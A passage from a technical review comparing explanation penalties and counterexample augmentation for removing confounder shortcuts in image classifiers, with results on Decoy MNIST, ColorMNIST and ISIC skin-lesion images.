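$$\sum_n\Big\{\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon\odot m_n),y_n\big)\Big\}$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss ℓ on image *x<sub>n</sub>* with label *y<sub>n</sub>*. In the second, ε is a change to the pixels, and multiplying it by the mask *m<sub>n</sub>* limits it to the masked region. No pixel may change by more than κ. The maximum selects the allowed change that gives the highest loss, and α sets the weight of this worst-case loss. Computing the maximum exactly is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues compare three substitutes for it.

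**Avg-Ex** uses the average loss over *J* random changes:

$$\frac{\alpha}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon_j\odot m_n),y_n\big),\qquad \epsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Each masked pixel gets independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Heo and colleagues tried values of σ from 0.03 to 2.

The noise is added to the original shade rather than replacing it, so a network can recover the shade by averaging pixels. The noise in the mean of *D* pixels has a standard deviation of only σ/√*D*, which is σ/4 for the 16 pixels of a corner square. In Heo and colleagues' version of Decoy MNIST, the decoy fills half the image, or 392 pixels, and the standard deviation is about σ/20.

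In their linear case, this quickly becomes a problem as the number of confounded features, *D*, grows. If the noise has variance 1 on each confounded feature and 0.1 on the one relevant feature, the relevant feature's share of the total fitted weight is 10/(*D* + 10). That is 91% with one confounded feature, 38% with 16 and about 2% with 392.

**PGD-Ex** searches for a harmful change by projected gradient descent:

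$$\alpha\,\ell\big(f(x_n+\epsilon_n^{*}\odot m_n),y_n\big)$$

To find ε\*, the program computes how the loss depends on each masked pixel, moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, and cuts back any change larger than κ. Heo and colleagues repeat this seven times and train on the result with the original label. This is close to Teso and Kersting's adversarial counterexamples. The search can shift all the pixels of a square the same way, so averaging doesn't cancel the change as it does with random noise.

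The search can stop at a change that is only locally the worst, so a low loss does not guarantee that every allowed change is harmless. It is also limited by κ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the shades for 7 and 3 in Decoy MNIST are 0.39 apart, so a search with a smaller κ cannot turn one shade into the other, although a counterexample with a random shade can.

**IBP-Ex** replaces the search with interval bound propagation. Each masked pixel becomes an interval from κ below its value to κ above it, and the other pixels stay fixed. The program carries the intervals through the network layer by layer and obtains a lower bound *l<sub>nk</sub>* and an upper bound *u<sub>nk</sub>* on the score of every class *k*. It then assumes the worst for each class:

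$$\alpha\,\ell\big(\tilde f_n,y_n\big),\qquad \tilde f_{nk}=\begin{cases}l_{nk}&\text{if }k=y_n\\u_{nk}&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No allowed change can produce a higher loss than this value, so if it is low, the loss is low for all of them, including those a search would miss.

The guaranteed bounds can be much too wide. Suppose two units both output the shade, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for networks with fewer than four layers. They also widen the intervals gradually during training, starting from zero.

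On skin-lesion images, IBP-Ex took 2.2 times as long to train as ERM, and PGD-Ex took 4.9 times as long. The input-gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long, so neither approach is faster to train in general.

### Noise is not replacement

The two equally confident logistic models from the RRR worked example, with weights of 2 and 0.1 on the shade, show how different these changes are. Suppose the shade is now the average of 16 pixels, all equal to 1, and the only other shade is −1. The table gives the average loss on the changed images for α = 1.

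| Change to the square | Shade weight 2 | Shade weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 (Avg-Ex) | 0.117 | 0.105 |
| Random replacement by 1 or −1 | 1.03 | 0.116 |
| Worst case, κ = 2 (PGD-Ex, IBP-Ex) | 1.96 | 0.127 |

The noise is as large as the shade, but it raises the loss of the model that relies on the shade by only 0.012 more than it raises the other model's. Random replacement raises it by about 0.9 more, because half of the copies have the wrong shade and averaging can't recover the original. PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex share a row because the worst case is easy to find exactly in a linear model, though the two can differ in a deep network.

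Counterexamples with replaced regions may still succeed on a dataset where Avg-Ex fails. Success with replacement also does not suggest that centred noise would have been enough, especially when the confounder covers many pixels.

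## Results on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST

Decoy MNIST is an easy test for both approaches, because an explanation penalty can use a mask that covers exactly the square, and counterfactual augmentation can replace the square with any shade of grey. The main comparisons on it date from 2017 to 2022 and use small networks that train in minutes.

In the standard version, which Ross and colleagues designed, the corner square measures 4 by 4 pixels and its grey level in the training images is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit. The square is therefore white for a 0 and nearly black (level 30) for a 9. Decoy Fashion-MNIST adds the same squares to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes. Both datasets have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

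When no image has a square, the network that Friedrich and colleagues use classifies 98.8% of test digits correctly but only 89.1% of test clothes. A method that removed all reliance on the square without otherwise reducing accuracy should reach about the same figures.

The random shade in a test image sometimes matches the label by chance. If the test shades come from the same ten levels as the training shades, this happens in one test image in ten. A network that scores 78.9% overall and gets all of those images right is correct on about 77% of the others.

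In 2017, Ross and colleagues tested only the penalty. Their network had two hidden layers, of 50 and 30 units, and scored 96% on ordinary MNIST test images. On Decoy MNIST, it scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. With the input-gradient penalty and a mask for every square, test accuracy returned to the level of ordinary MNIST. This showed that a penalty could work, but not whether extra images would have done as well.

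### Six methods on the same images

Friedrich and colleagues run the same test on counterexamples and five loss-based methods. Their network has two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. They train it for 50 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 256 images. Every training image has a correct mask, which marks the square for most methods and the digit or garment for HINT, which rewards attention to the object. For counterexamples, each image has one randomized copy.

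The table gives each network's average accuracy and standard deviation, in percent, over five training runs from different random starting points.

| Training | Digits, train | Digits, test | Clothes, train | Clothes, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no squares in the data | 99.8 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.3 | 89.1 ± 0.5 |
| ERM | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 78.9 ± 1.1 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 58.3 ± 2.5 |
| RRR | 99.9 ± 0.1 | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 98.7 ± 0.3 | 89.4 ± 0.4 |
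| RBR | 100 ± 0.0 | 99.1 ± 0.1 | 96.6 ± 2.3 | 87.6 ± 0.8 |
| Counterexamples | 99.9 ± 0.0 | 98.9 ± 0.2 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 87.7 ± 0.8 |
| RRR-G | 99.7 ± 0.2 | 97.4 ± 0.7 | 90.2 ± 1.6 | 78.6 ± 4.0 |
| CDEP | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 0.7 | 89.8 ± 2.7 | 76.7 ± 3.5 |
| HINT | 97.6 ± 0.3 | 96.6 ± 0.4 | 99.0 ± 0.9 | 58.2 ± 2.3 |

The squares reduce the ERM network's score by 19.9 points on Decoy MNIST, and all six methods recover at least 17.7 of those points. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST the squares reduce the score by 30.8 points, and the methods differ much more. RRR recovers the whole loss, counterexamples and RBR about 95% of it, RRR-G and CDEP around 60 to 65%, and HINT none.

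Some gaps in the table are small enough to have arisen by chance. With five runs per method, the standard error of the gap between two averages is √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/5), where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two methods' standard deviations. A gap under about two and a half standard errors is weak evidence of a real difference.

- RRR and counterexamples are level on digits. The gap is 0.1 points and its standard error is also 0.1.
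- On clothes, RRR leads counterexamples by 1.7 points, with a standard error of 0.4, so luck in the five runs is an unlikely explanation.
- RBR's lead of 0.3 points over RRR on digits also exceeds the spread, but it amounts to 30 test images out of 10,000. On clothes RBR is 1.8 points behind.
- RRR-G and CDEP are level with each other on both datasets. On clothes both are about ten points behind RRR, RBR and counterexamples, well outside the spread.

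RRR-G and CDEP probably do badly on Decoy Fashion-MNIST because the penalty makes the clothes themselves harder to learn. A network that used the square's shade freely would classify almost every training image correctly, as the ERM network does. The RRR-G and CDEP networks get only about 90% right, so they probably make little use of the square. The HINT network gets 99.0% of training images and 58.2% of test images right, the same as ERM, so it has kept the shortcut.

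RRR's lead on Decoy Fashion-MNIST may partly reflect uneven tuning. For each loss-based method, Friedrich and colleagues chose the λ between 0.01 and 1,000,000 that gave the best accuracy on the test images. They ran counterexamples, which have no λ, at a single setting, with one copy per image.

### One copy or several

In 2020, Schramowski and colleagues varied the number of counterexamples per training image on Decoy Fashion-MNIST, using a fully connected network with the same settings as Ross and colleagues'. Without correction, the network scored 48% on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, three raised it to 85%, and five left it at 85%. RRR also scored 85%. They report whole percentages and no spread between runs, so the tied methods could still differ by half a point or so.

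Counterexamples were three points behind RRR with one copy but matched it with three. Random copies leave a weak cue in the data that a network can use in doubtful cases. This cue fades as copies are added, which would explain why the gap closed.

With no squares in the images, Friedrich and colleagues' network gets 1.2% of digits and 10.9% of clothes wrong, which suggests that doubtful cases are rare among digits but common among clothes. If a network still relies slightly on the square's shade, its accuracy should therefore fall very little on digits and noticeably on clothes, as it does in their table. Their 1.7-point gap may be due more to using a single copy than to counterexamples as a method. They did not try more copies, so this is an inference from a different network.

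Training takes longer with more copies, but at the rate of Friedrich and colleagues' runs, three copies per image would still take less time than RRR.

### Masks that are incomplete or in the wrong place

RRR, RBR and counterexamples all reach ceiling accuracy on Decoy MNIST, and the quality of the masks distinguishes them far better than accuracy does. Friedrich and colleagues repeated the training with three kinds of faulty mask. The first covers only half of the square, the second is a 5 by 3 pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, touching neither the square nor the digit, and the third is empty. For counterexamples, they randomized the corresponding pixels in the copies.

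The table shows the change in test accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, with digits before the slash and clothes after it.

| Method | Correct mask | Half of the square | Wrong place | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 / +31.1 | +19.6 / +24.2 | +3.3 / +1.4 | +1.0 / +1.3 |
| RBR | +20.2 / +29.3 | +17.2 / +16.0 | −22.1 / −37.3 | +1.5 / +1.4 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 / +29.4 | +6.7 / +3.4 | +0.3 / −1.2 | +0.2 / −0.4 |
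| RRR-G | +18.5 / +20.3 | +9.5 / +12.4 | −4.2 / +7.9 | +1.8 / +0.5 |
| CDEP | +18.2 / +18.4 | +17.9 / +16.8 | +17.8 / +12.2 | +3.5 / +6.0 |
| HINT | +17.7 / −0.1 | +17.7 / +21.0 | +4.1 / −3.2 | −0.4 / −2.3 |

On Decoy MNIST, RRR works nearly as well with a mask that covers half of the decoy square as with one that covers all of it. Counterexamples lose two thirds of their benefit with the half mask, because the other half of the square keeps its shade in every copy. On Decoy Fashion-MNIST, their remaining gain of 3.4 points is smaller than its spread of 3.9. Friedrich and colleagues describe incomplete and correct masks as nearly on par for all methods. Their own figures for counterexamples and RRR-G contradict this, though they discuss the weakness of counterexamples separately.

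It is less obvious why half a mask is enough for RRR, since the penalty doesn't apply to the gradients in the other half. It is probably enough because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. A filter that responds to the shade in the top half of the square also responds to it in the bottom half, so a penalty on one half reduces the network's reliance on both. A fully connected network has separate weights for each pixel, so it might still be able to use the unmasked half. Friedrich and colleagues tested only the convolutional network.

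A newer method related to RRR has a similar tolerance. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) introduced R4, which penalizes the largest masked gradient within a set distance of each training image when only the masked pixels may change. Its penalty is therefore less local than RRR's. When Ghitu et al. distorted the masks on Decoy MNIST, shrinking them did little harm, while enlarging them did the most because an enlarged mask also suppresses useful pixels.

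These results suggest that a gradient penalty can still work when the mask is somewhat too small, while a counterexample needs a mask that covers the whole confounder. Using a larger mask for counterexamples would do little harm when the confounder is a square in an otherwise black corner, but it could remove part of the object when the confounder is beside a skin lesion or around a bird.

The misplaced masks serve as a control, since a method that works by using the mask should stop working when the mask marks the wrong region. Counterexamples clearly pass this test, and RRR's gain of 3.3 points on digits is well within its spread of 6.4. CDEP fails the test because it gains 17.8 points on digits with masks that miss the square altogether, compared with 18.2 with correct masks, and the spreads are below two points.

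CDEP's effect on the digit network therefore does not depend on knowing where the square is. Friedrich and colleagues call this worrying and also cite CDEP's gains with empty masks, but those gains (3.5 ± 4.5 and 6.0 ± 8.7) are too noisy to be strong evidence. One possible explanation is the very large λ they used for CDEP, 1,000,000. A penalty that strong on any patch could change the shared filters enough to weaken the network's response to the corners. If so, the penalty acts as a general restraint on the network, and a developer might get the same effect without drawing any masks.

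With misplaced masks, by contrast, RBR falls 22.1 points below ERM on digits, with a spread of 39.6. Spreads that large arise when some runs collapse to guessing and others don't, which Friedrich and colleagues suspect happened here.

On clothes, HINT gains nothing from complete masks of the garment but 21 points from masks of half the garment, a difference the paper doesn't explain. It attributes HINT's failure with complete masks to rewarding the right region without penalizing the wrong one. But the half masks use the same kind of reward, so that cannot be the whole reason. The chosen λ was 0.1 for clothes and 1,000 for digits, and HINT was among the methods whose training sometimes crashed. The 58.2% may therefore be due to a poor setting as easily as to a flaw in the idea.

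### How many masks each method needs

In all these tests, every training image had a mask. To find out how few masks were enough, Friedrich and colleagues trained each method on random subsets of the masks. RRR needed a few dozen masks to overcome the decoy squares. Counterexamples needed considerably more, the most of any method compared.

The results differ because the two methods use masks differently. Augmentation adds counterexamples to the training set, but a few dozen among 60,000 images barely dilute the confounder. A penalty affects the network's parameters whenever a batch contains a masked image, and the developer can make this effect as strong as they like by raising λ. With 50 masks and batches of 256, only about one batch in five contains a masked image, yet this was enough to change the shared filters.

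The number of masked images needed can depend heavily on how often they appear in training. On their 5-by-5 colour images, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masked images to switch the network from one rule to the other, but 50 were enough when they made sure every batch contained some.

*Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also found that a few masks are enough, this time with a different kind of network. It used a variant of Decoy MNIST with a square in each corner. The network scored 98.7% when trained without the squares and 72.5% when trained with them. Feedback on 189 training images, about 0.4% of the total, raised the score to within 1.7 points of 98.7%.

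Ghitu and colleagues found that RRR needed many more masks. In their experiments, the accuracy of RRR and IBP-Ex, the interval-bound method, on the worst group of test images fell quickly as they removed masks. The accuracy of Cert-R4, the version of R4 that uses guaranteed bounds on the gradient, held up until almost no masks were left. Their network was fully connected, so what it learned about one corner did not automatically transfer to the others. They also measured accuracy on the worst group, whereas Friedrich and colleagues measured average accuracy. Either difference could explain the disagreement. The finding that RRR needs only a few dozen masks is therefore limited to one small convolutional network.

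The number of masks a method needs matters only if masks take a lot of work to make. A short program can find every square in Decoy MNIST, and a developer who can find a real confounder the same way loses little by choosing the method that needs more masks.

### Correcting a network that already uses the square

Developers often discover a confounder after training. Friedrich and colleagues simulated this by training with ERM for 50 epochs, until the network relied heavily on the squares, and then switching on each method. Counterexamples, RRR, RRR-G and HINT all restored test accuracy, but CDEP and RBR did not.

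When RRR's penalty was switched on, the explanation loss shot up and accuracy dropped sharply before it rose. The penalty's formula makes this unsurprising. In ordinary training, the penalty grows gradually with the network's confidence, but a trained network is already confident and sensitive to the square, so the same λ produces a very large term at once. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that more tuning would avoid the drop. They think the same of RBR, whose loss is hard to balance against the classification loss.

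Counterexamples involve no such jump, because they change only the data and leave the loss function as it is. This is an argument for using them when a developer wants to repair an existing model with little experimentation. The 2021 Bayesian network shows that a loss-based correction can also work when added late, though that network had trained for only one epoch without feedback before training for 17 with it.

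### Penalties against each other, on squares and on colours

In 2020, Rieger and colleagues compared three penalties but did not test counterexamples. They averaged their results over thirty runs and chose λ on validation data. The penalties were CDEP, RRR and expected gradients, which averages gradients at points between an image and other images from the training data.

The experiments used two datasets, Decoy MNIST and ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits. ColorMNIST reverses the colours at test time, so a network that classifies by colour gets every image wrong.

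| Test accuracy (%) | ERM | CDEP | RRR | Expected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy MNIST | 60.1 ± 5.1 | 97.2 ± 0.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 97.8 ± 0.2 |
| ColorMNIST | 0.2 ± 0.2 | 31.0 ± 2.3 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 10.0 ± 0.1 |

The penalties are roughly equal on Decoy MNIST for most purposes, as Rieger and colleagues say. But with thirty runs, RRR's 1.8-point lead over CDEP is well beyond chance, and Friedrich and colleagues later found almost the same lead, 1.7 points. Rieger and colleagues point out that the task is easy because the square is always in a corner and never overlaps with the digit.

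On ColorMNIST, where no mask can separate colour from shape, RRR had no effect. Expected gradients reached 10.0% only when the penalty was so strong that the network gave the same answer for every image, which is no better than chance. CDEP clearly improved accuracy, but the network still got more than two thirds of the digits wrong.

Recolouring the digit would be a simple way to make a counterexample for ColorMNIST. Rieger and colleagues think augmentation is often infeasible in practice, because of the computation required or because the images are hard to construct, and they concede that converting the ColorMNIST images to a single colour channel would solve the task. Results on ColorMNIST therefore give some evidence about which penalties can address an entangled confounder, but not about how penalties compare with augmentation.

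They also measured training time and memory on Decoy MNIST. CDEP took 17.1 seconds per epoch and RRR 11.2, against 4.7 for ERM. Peak memory was 0.068 GB for CDEP, 0.046 for RRR and 0.027 for ERM. CDEP's promised computational savings therefore did not appear when the whole network was trainable, but they did when Rieger and colleagues froze the early layers.

ColorMNIST has remained useful for longer than Decoy MNIST, as it still separates the methods compared here by wide margins. In *Learning to Look*, Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025) replaced human masks with maps from a vision-language model, a program that finds the part of an image matching a phrase such as "digit". They then trained the network to bring its own attribution maps closer to these. On Decoy MNIST the method scored 96.2%, slightly below the figures they list for RRR (99.0%), CDEP (97.2%) and a method based on human-chosen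 concepts (98.9%). On ColorMNIST it scored 64.9%, against 50.9% for the concept method and 31.0% for CDEP.

Their method spares users from drawing masks, but they still have to identify the confounder themselves. For Decoy MNIST, the list of background phrases included "corner patch", which names the confounder.

### Why these results cannot rank the methods

On Decoy MNIST, a convolutional network trained without squares makes about 120 errors in 10,000 test images. The RRR network makes about 120, the counterexample network 110 and the RBR network 90. Once a method reaches this level, the test score can't distinguish it from a better one. A method that removed all use of the squares' shade would score the same as one that left the network using it for ambiguous digits, because so few digits are ambiguous.

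Decoy Fashion-MNIST leaves more room for improvement, and the methods rank differently on it. RBR drops from first place to a tie for second, and HINT goes from recovering most of the lost accuracy to recovering none. RRR and counterexamples are near the top on both datasets, which is a fair reason to try them first, but the gap between them is small enough that the number of counterexample copies could change which one ranks higher.

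Comparing improvements across papers doesn't help because the baseline results differ. The next table shows ERM and RRR results on what is nominally the same dataset.

| Source | Network | ERM (%) | RRR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | fully connected | 55 | about 96 |
| Rieger and colleagues | convolutional | 60.1 | 99.0 |
| Friedrich and colleagues | convolutional | 78.9 | 98.8 |
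| Ghitu and colleagues | fully connected | 63.9 | 92.2 |

RRR improves accuracy by 39 points in Rieger and colleagues' experiment and by 20 in Friedrich and colleagues', although the final accuracies are almost identical and so are the two networks' convolutional layers. The gains differ because the uncorrected network was less accurate in Rieger and colleagues' experiment. Its accuracy probably depends on details such as weight decay and the length of training.

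The last row shows that the ceiling depends on the network as well as the dataset. Ghitu and colleagues report averages over groups of test images, and on their fully connected network RRR finished several points below Cert-R4, which reached 97.0%. IBP-Ex, the only method in their table that trains purely on changed pixels, scored 89.7%, two and a half points below RRR. On the worst group, ERM scored 22.4%, IBP-Ex 83.7%, RRR 85.4% and Cert-R4 94.7%. Worst-group accuracy on a fully connected network can thus still separate some methods on Decoy MNIST, but RRR and IBP-Ex, the two that matter most here, are indistinguishable given their spreads of 5.9 and 4.2.

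Even a clear ranking of the methods would apply only to small, perfectly predictive confounders that never touch the object. None of the six methods improved accuracy on Friedrich and colleagues' skin-lesion images. Harder synthetic tests include Heo and colleagues' half-image decoy and a November 2026 dataset from Dembinsky and colleagues. The latter places Fashion-MNIST garments on photographic backgrounds and varies the confounder's type and strength.

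## Results on skin-lesion images

Rieger and colleagues built a benchmark for telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, using 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images with a firm diagnosis from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). The photographs contain an unplanned confounder, because coloured patches appear beside about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children, which would explain why none appear beside malignant lesions.

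### A patch that only benign lesions have

Patches identify only some of the benign lesions, whereas the shade of the square in Decoy MNIST identifies every training digit. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Every lesion with a patch in this archive is therefore benign, while 19.5% of those without one are malignant, compared with 11.5% of all lesions. Calling every patched lesion benign and every other lesion malignant would be right for only 53% of the images. A network therefore also has to learn something about the lesions, and a single confounder strength *p* poorly describes how patches relate to diagnosis.

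The one-sided pattern also limits what a mask can correct. Malignant images have no patches, so their masks are empty and an explanation penalty acts only on benign images. Counterexamples also change only benign images. Unlike a square with another digit's shade, a randomized patch does not contradict the confounder, because patches still appear only beside benign lesions. A malignant lesion with a pasted patch would contradict the confounder, but none of the three main comparisons used such images for training.

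Rieger and colleagues made the masks with a program that divides each image into segments of similar colour and keeps those that differ strongly from a typical light skin tone. Nauta and colleagues found that these masks did not always cover the whole patch, so they enlarged them. On Decoy MNIST, incomplete masks hurt counterexamples much more than they hurt RRR, and the same could happen on skin-lesion images.

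### Two studies with a pretrained network

Rieger and colleagues used a VGG16 network pretrained to classify everyday photographs. They trained only its fully connected layers and weighted the loss so that both classes counted equally. They report AUC and F1, averaged over three runs. AUC is the probability that the network scores a random malignant image as more likely to be malignant than a random benign one. F1 combines the share of malignant images the network finds with the share of its malignant predictions that are correct.

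| Training | AUC, no patches | F1, no patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| ERM without the patched training images | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| RRR | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP improves on ERM by 0.02 in AUC and 0.05 in F1 on patch-free images. But deleting the patched images from the training set achieves more than half of the F1 gain without an explanation penalty. CDEP's remaining lead of 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1 is small given that it comes from three runs.

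RRR did much worse than ERM, and Rieger and colleagues conclude that penalizing gradients impedes the learning of relevant features. However, a low learning rate may account for a good part of RRR's deficit. Memory limits and unstable losses forced Rieger's group to train RRR with small batches and a learning rate of 0.00001, and they could not search widely for better values. Nauta and colleagues trained an ordinary VGG16 at the same learning rate and got an AUC of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.49 on all test images, well below the ERM results in the table.

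Friedrich and colleagues also used a pretrained VGG16. They trained it on 80% of the images, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged accuracy over five runs. They made two test sets with the same malignant images, one where no benign lesion has a patch and one where every benign lesion does.

| Training | Accuracy, patch-free benign (%) | Accuracy, patched benign (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 93.0 ± 0.3 |
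| RRR | 88.1 ± 0.4 | 94.2 ± 0.3 |
| RRR-G | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 |
| RBR | 80.3 ± 5.6 | 94.5 ± 1.4 |
| CDEP | 87.9 ± 0.5 | 92.3 ± 0.3 |
| HINT | 87.7 ± 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.2 |
| Counterexamples | 87.5 ± 0.5 | 92.6 ± 0.2 |

No method beats ERM on the patch-free set. RRR matches it, and counterexamples score 0.9 points lower, a gap of nearly three standard errors. Patched lesions may simply be easier to classify, so the higher scores on the patched set don't show that the networks still use the patches, although Friedrich and colleagues take them as a sign of this. Heo and colleagues point out that patched lesions appear at a consistently smaller scale. In Nauta and colleagues' test, lesions whose patches had been painted over were still much easier to recognise as benign than lesions that never had a patch.

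The patched set contains one hint in RRR's favour. If the ERM network already gets nearly all the patched benign lesions right, as Nauta and colleagues' VGG16 does, then RRR's extra 1.2 points must come from cancers. Cancers make up roughly a fifth of that set, so RRR would be detecting about six percentage points more of them but raising more false alarms on patch-free benign lesions, a trade-off that overall accuracy doesn't show.

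Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of the patch the attribution maps mark as important. With input gradients, the share fell from 33% under ERM to 17% under RRR, but stayed at 33% with counterexamples. They see the reductions as evidence that penalties help even where accuracy does not improve. However, RRR trains on input gradients directly. With LIME, which none of the penalties uses in training, the share was 64% for ERM, 59% for RRR and 62% for counterexamples. RRR-G lowered it to 35%, the only large reduction with LIME.

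### Worst-group accuracy and missed cancers

Heo and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers from scratch. They used 75% of the images for training, 10% for choosing settings and 15% for testing, and repeated each experiment three times. They grouped the images into benign lesions without a patch, benign lesions with one, and cancers. The methods compared include Avg-Ex, which adds random noise to the patch, PGD-Ex, which searches for the most harmful change to it, and IBP-Ex, which computes guaranteed bounds over all such changes.

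| Training | Patch-free benign (%) | Patched benign (%) | Cancers (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 55.9 ± 2.3 | 96.5 ± 2.4 | 79.6 ± 6.6 | 55.9 ± 2.3 |
| RRR | 67.1 ± 4.8 | 99.0 ± 1.0 | 63.2 ± 11.3 | 60.2 ± 7.4 |
| CDEP | 72.1 ± 5.4 | 98.9 ± 0.7 | 62.2 ± 4.7 | 60.9 ± 3.0 |
| Avg-Ex | 62.3 ± 11.7 | 97.8 ± 0.8 | 71.0 ± 16.7 | 55.2 ± 6.6 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 ± 5.4 | 99.0 ± 0.3 | 71.7 ± 6.7 | 64.4 ± 4.3 |
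| IBP-Ex | 68.4 ± 3.4 | 98.5 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 4.8 | 64.2 ± 1.2 |
| PGD-Ex with RRR | 69.6 ± 2.8 | 98.8 ± 0.6 | 70.4 ± 4.1 | 67.5 ± 1.1 |
| IBP-Ex with RRR | 66.6 ± 3.1 | 99.6 ± 0.2 | 68.9 ± 4.7 | 65.2 ± 1.8 |

The last column averages the lowest group score of each run, so it can be lower than any of the group averages beside it.

PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex clearly beat ERM on the worst group. Their lead over the penalties is less certain. PGD-Ex is 4.2 points ahead of RRR, but the standard error of that gap is 4.9 because RRR's results vary widely between runs. Combining PGD-Ex with RRR gives the highest average and the smallest spread. Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training, which needs group labels but no masks, scored 58.5 ± 10.7.

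Every method in the table gains accuracy on patch-free benign lesions and loses it on cancers. The penalties lose the most on cancers. RRR gains 11.2 points on the benign lesions and loses 16.4 on cancers, and CDEP gains 16.2 and loses 17.4. PGD-Ex gains 9.5 and loses 7.9.

Some loss of accuracy on cancers is expected when a network stops using the patch. No cancer image has a patch, so an ERM network can use a missing patch as a sign of cancer, and part of its 79.6% comes from this confounder. When the network relies less on that sign, it classifies fewer patch-free lesions as malignant, including fewer actual cancers.

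But a network can also call fewer lesions malignant without relying any less on the patch. Changing 19% of the ERM network's "malignant" answers to "benign" at random would bring its accuracy to about 64% on both patch-free benign lesions and cancers. That matches the worst-group accuracy of PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex and exceeds that of RRR and CDEP, though the network would still depend on patches as much as before. Moving its decision threshold would normally do better than random changes. Of the methods in the table, only PGD-Ex with RRR has a worst-group accuracy well above 64%.

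In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues repeated several of these methods on ISIC and found a similar ranking. Worst-group accuracy was 51.7% for ERM, 63.0% for RRR, 69.6% for IBP-Ex and 70.9% for IBP-Ex with RRR. The gap between RRR and IBP-Ex is again smaller than the spread between runs, which was 11.7 points for IBP-Ex. Average accuracy over the groups was 82.0% for ERM and 72.5% for RRR. Ghitu and colleagues attribute RRR's lower average to poor learning from the whole image, since the network had low sensitivity to both the patch and the lesion.

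The highest score, 78.2 ± 4.5, came from Rand-R4, the version of the R4 penalty that samples changes to the patch at random. This makes it hard to attribute IBP-Ex's lead over RRR to augmentation itself. Unlike RRR, both IBP-Ex and Rand-R4 cover images some distance from the training image. On small skin images with artificial decoys, which are closer to Decoy MNIST, RRR and IBP-Ex scored about the same, at 68.3% and 67.5%.

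### Taking patches out and putting them in

Group accuracies compare different lesions with and without patches. Editing the patch in a given photograph tests the network's dependence on it more directly.

Heo and colleagues filled the patches in benign test images with a mean colour that resembles bare skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.0% to 62.2 ± 17.0% with PGD-Ex, from 98.5% to 81.6 ± 16.5% with IBP-Ex, and from 99.6% to 82.5 ± 9.5% with IBP-Ex plus RRR. The PGD-Ex network therefore relied on the patch to classify more than a third of these lesions as benign, even though its worst-group accuracy was among the best.

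Heo and colleagues attribute IBP-Ex's smaller drop to its guarantee, which covers large changes that a search can miss. With three runs and spreads this wide, the difference between the two methods could be chance. The test also doesn't establish how much either method reduced the dependence, because the paper gives no ERM or RRR figures for it.

Nauta and colleagues ran the test on an ordinary VGG16 and used a generative network to paint skin over the patches. This lowered accuracy on patched benign lesions from 99.9% to 78.8%. They also inserted patches into 361 malignant test images, leaving out those where the patch would have covered part of the lesion. The share of cancers the VGG16 detected fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. Painting skin over the same spot caused no such drop, so the patch itself was responsible.

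This effect is far larger than any in the patch-free tests, which only remove a cue. Except for RBR's, Friedrich and colleagues' networks all score about 88% on patch-free images, but they could still differ greatly on images of cancers with patches.

Nauta and colleagues also retrained the network after painting over every patch in the training images. Unlike CAIPI-style counterexamples, the painted images replaced the originals, so no patches remained in the training set. Removing patches from the test images then barely changed accuracy on benign lesions, which went from 99.9% to 99.3%, but inserting patches still reduced detection of cancers from 83.9% to 51.2%. The retrained network had seen no patches in training, so it had not been trained to ignore them. Nauta and colleagues suggest that it responded unreliably to an unfamiliar object. Training on cancers with inserted patches would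 address this directly, but they inserted patches only for testing.

On patch-free test images, the retraining raised accuracy on benign lesions from 53.7% to 58.6% but lowered detection of cancers from 90.2% to 86.8%, the same kind of tradeoff as with Heo and colleagues' methods.

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) compared penalties by retraining the last layers of three networks on ISIC images from 2019. They tested two confounders. One was a piece of text that they had added to some training images of one class. The other was the band-aid, a name that Rieger and colleagues also use for the coloured patches.

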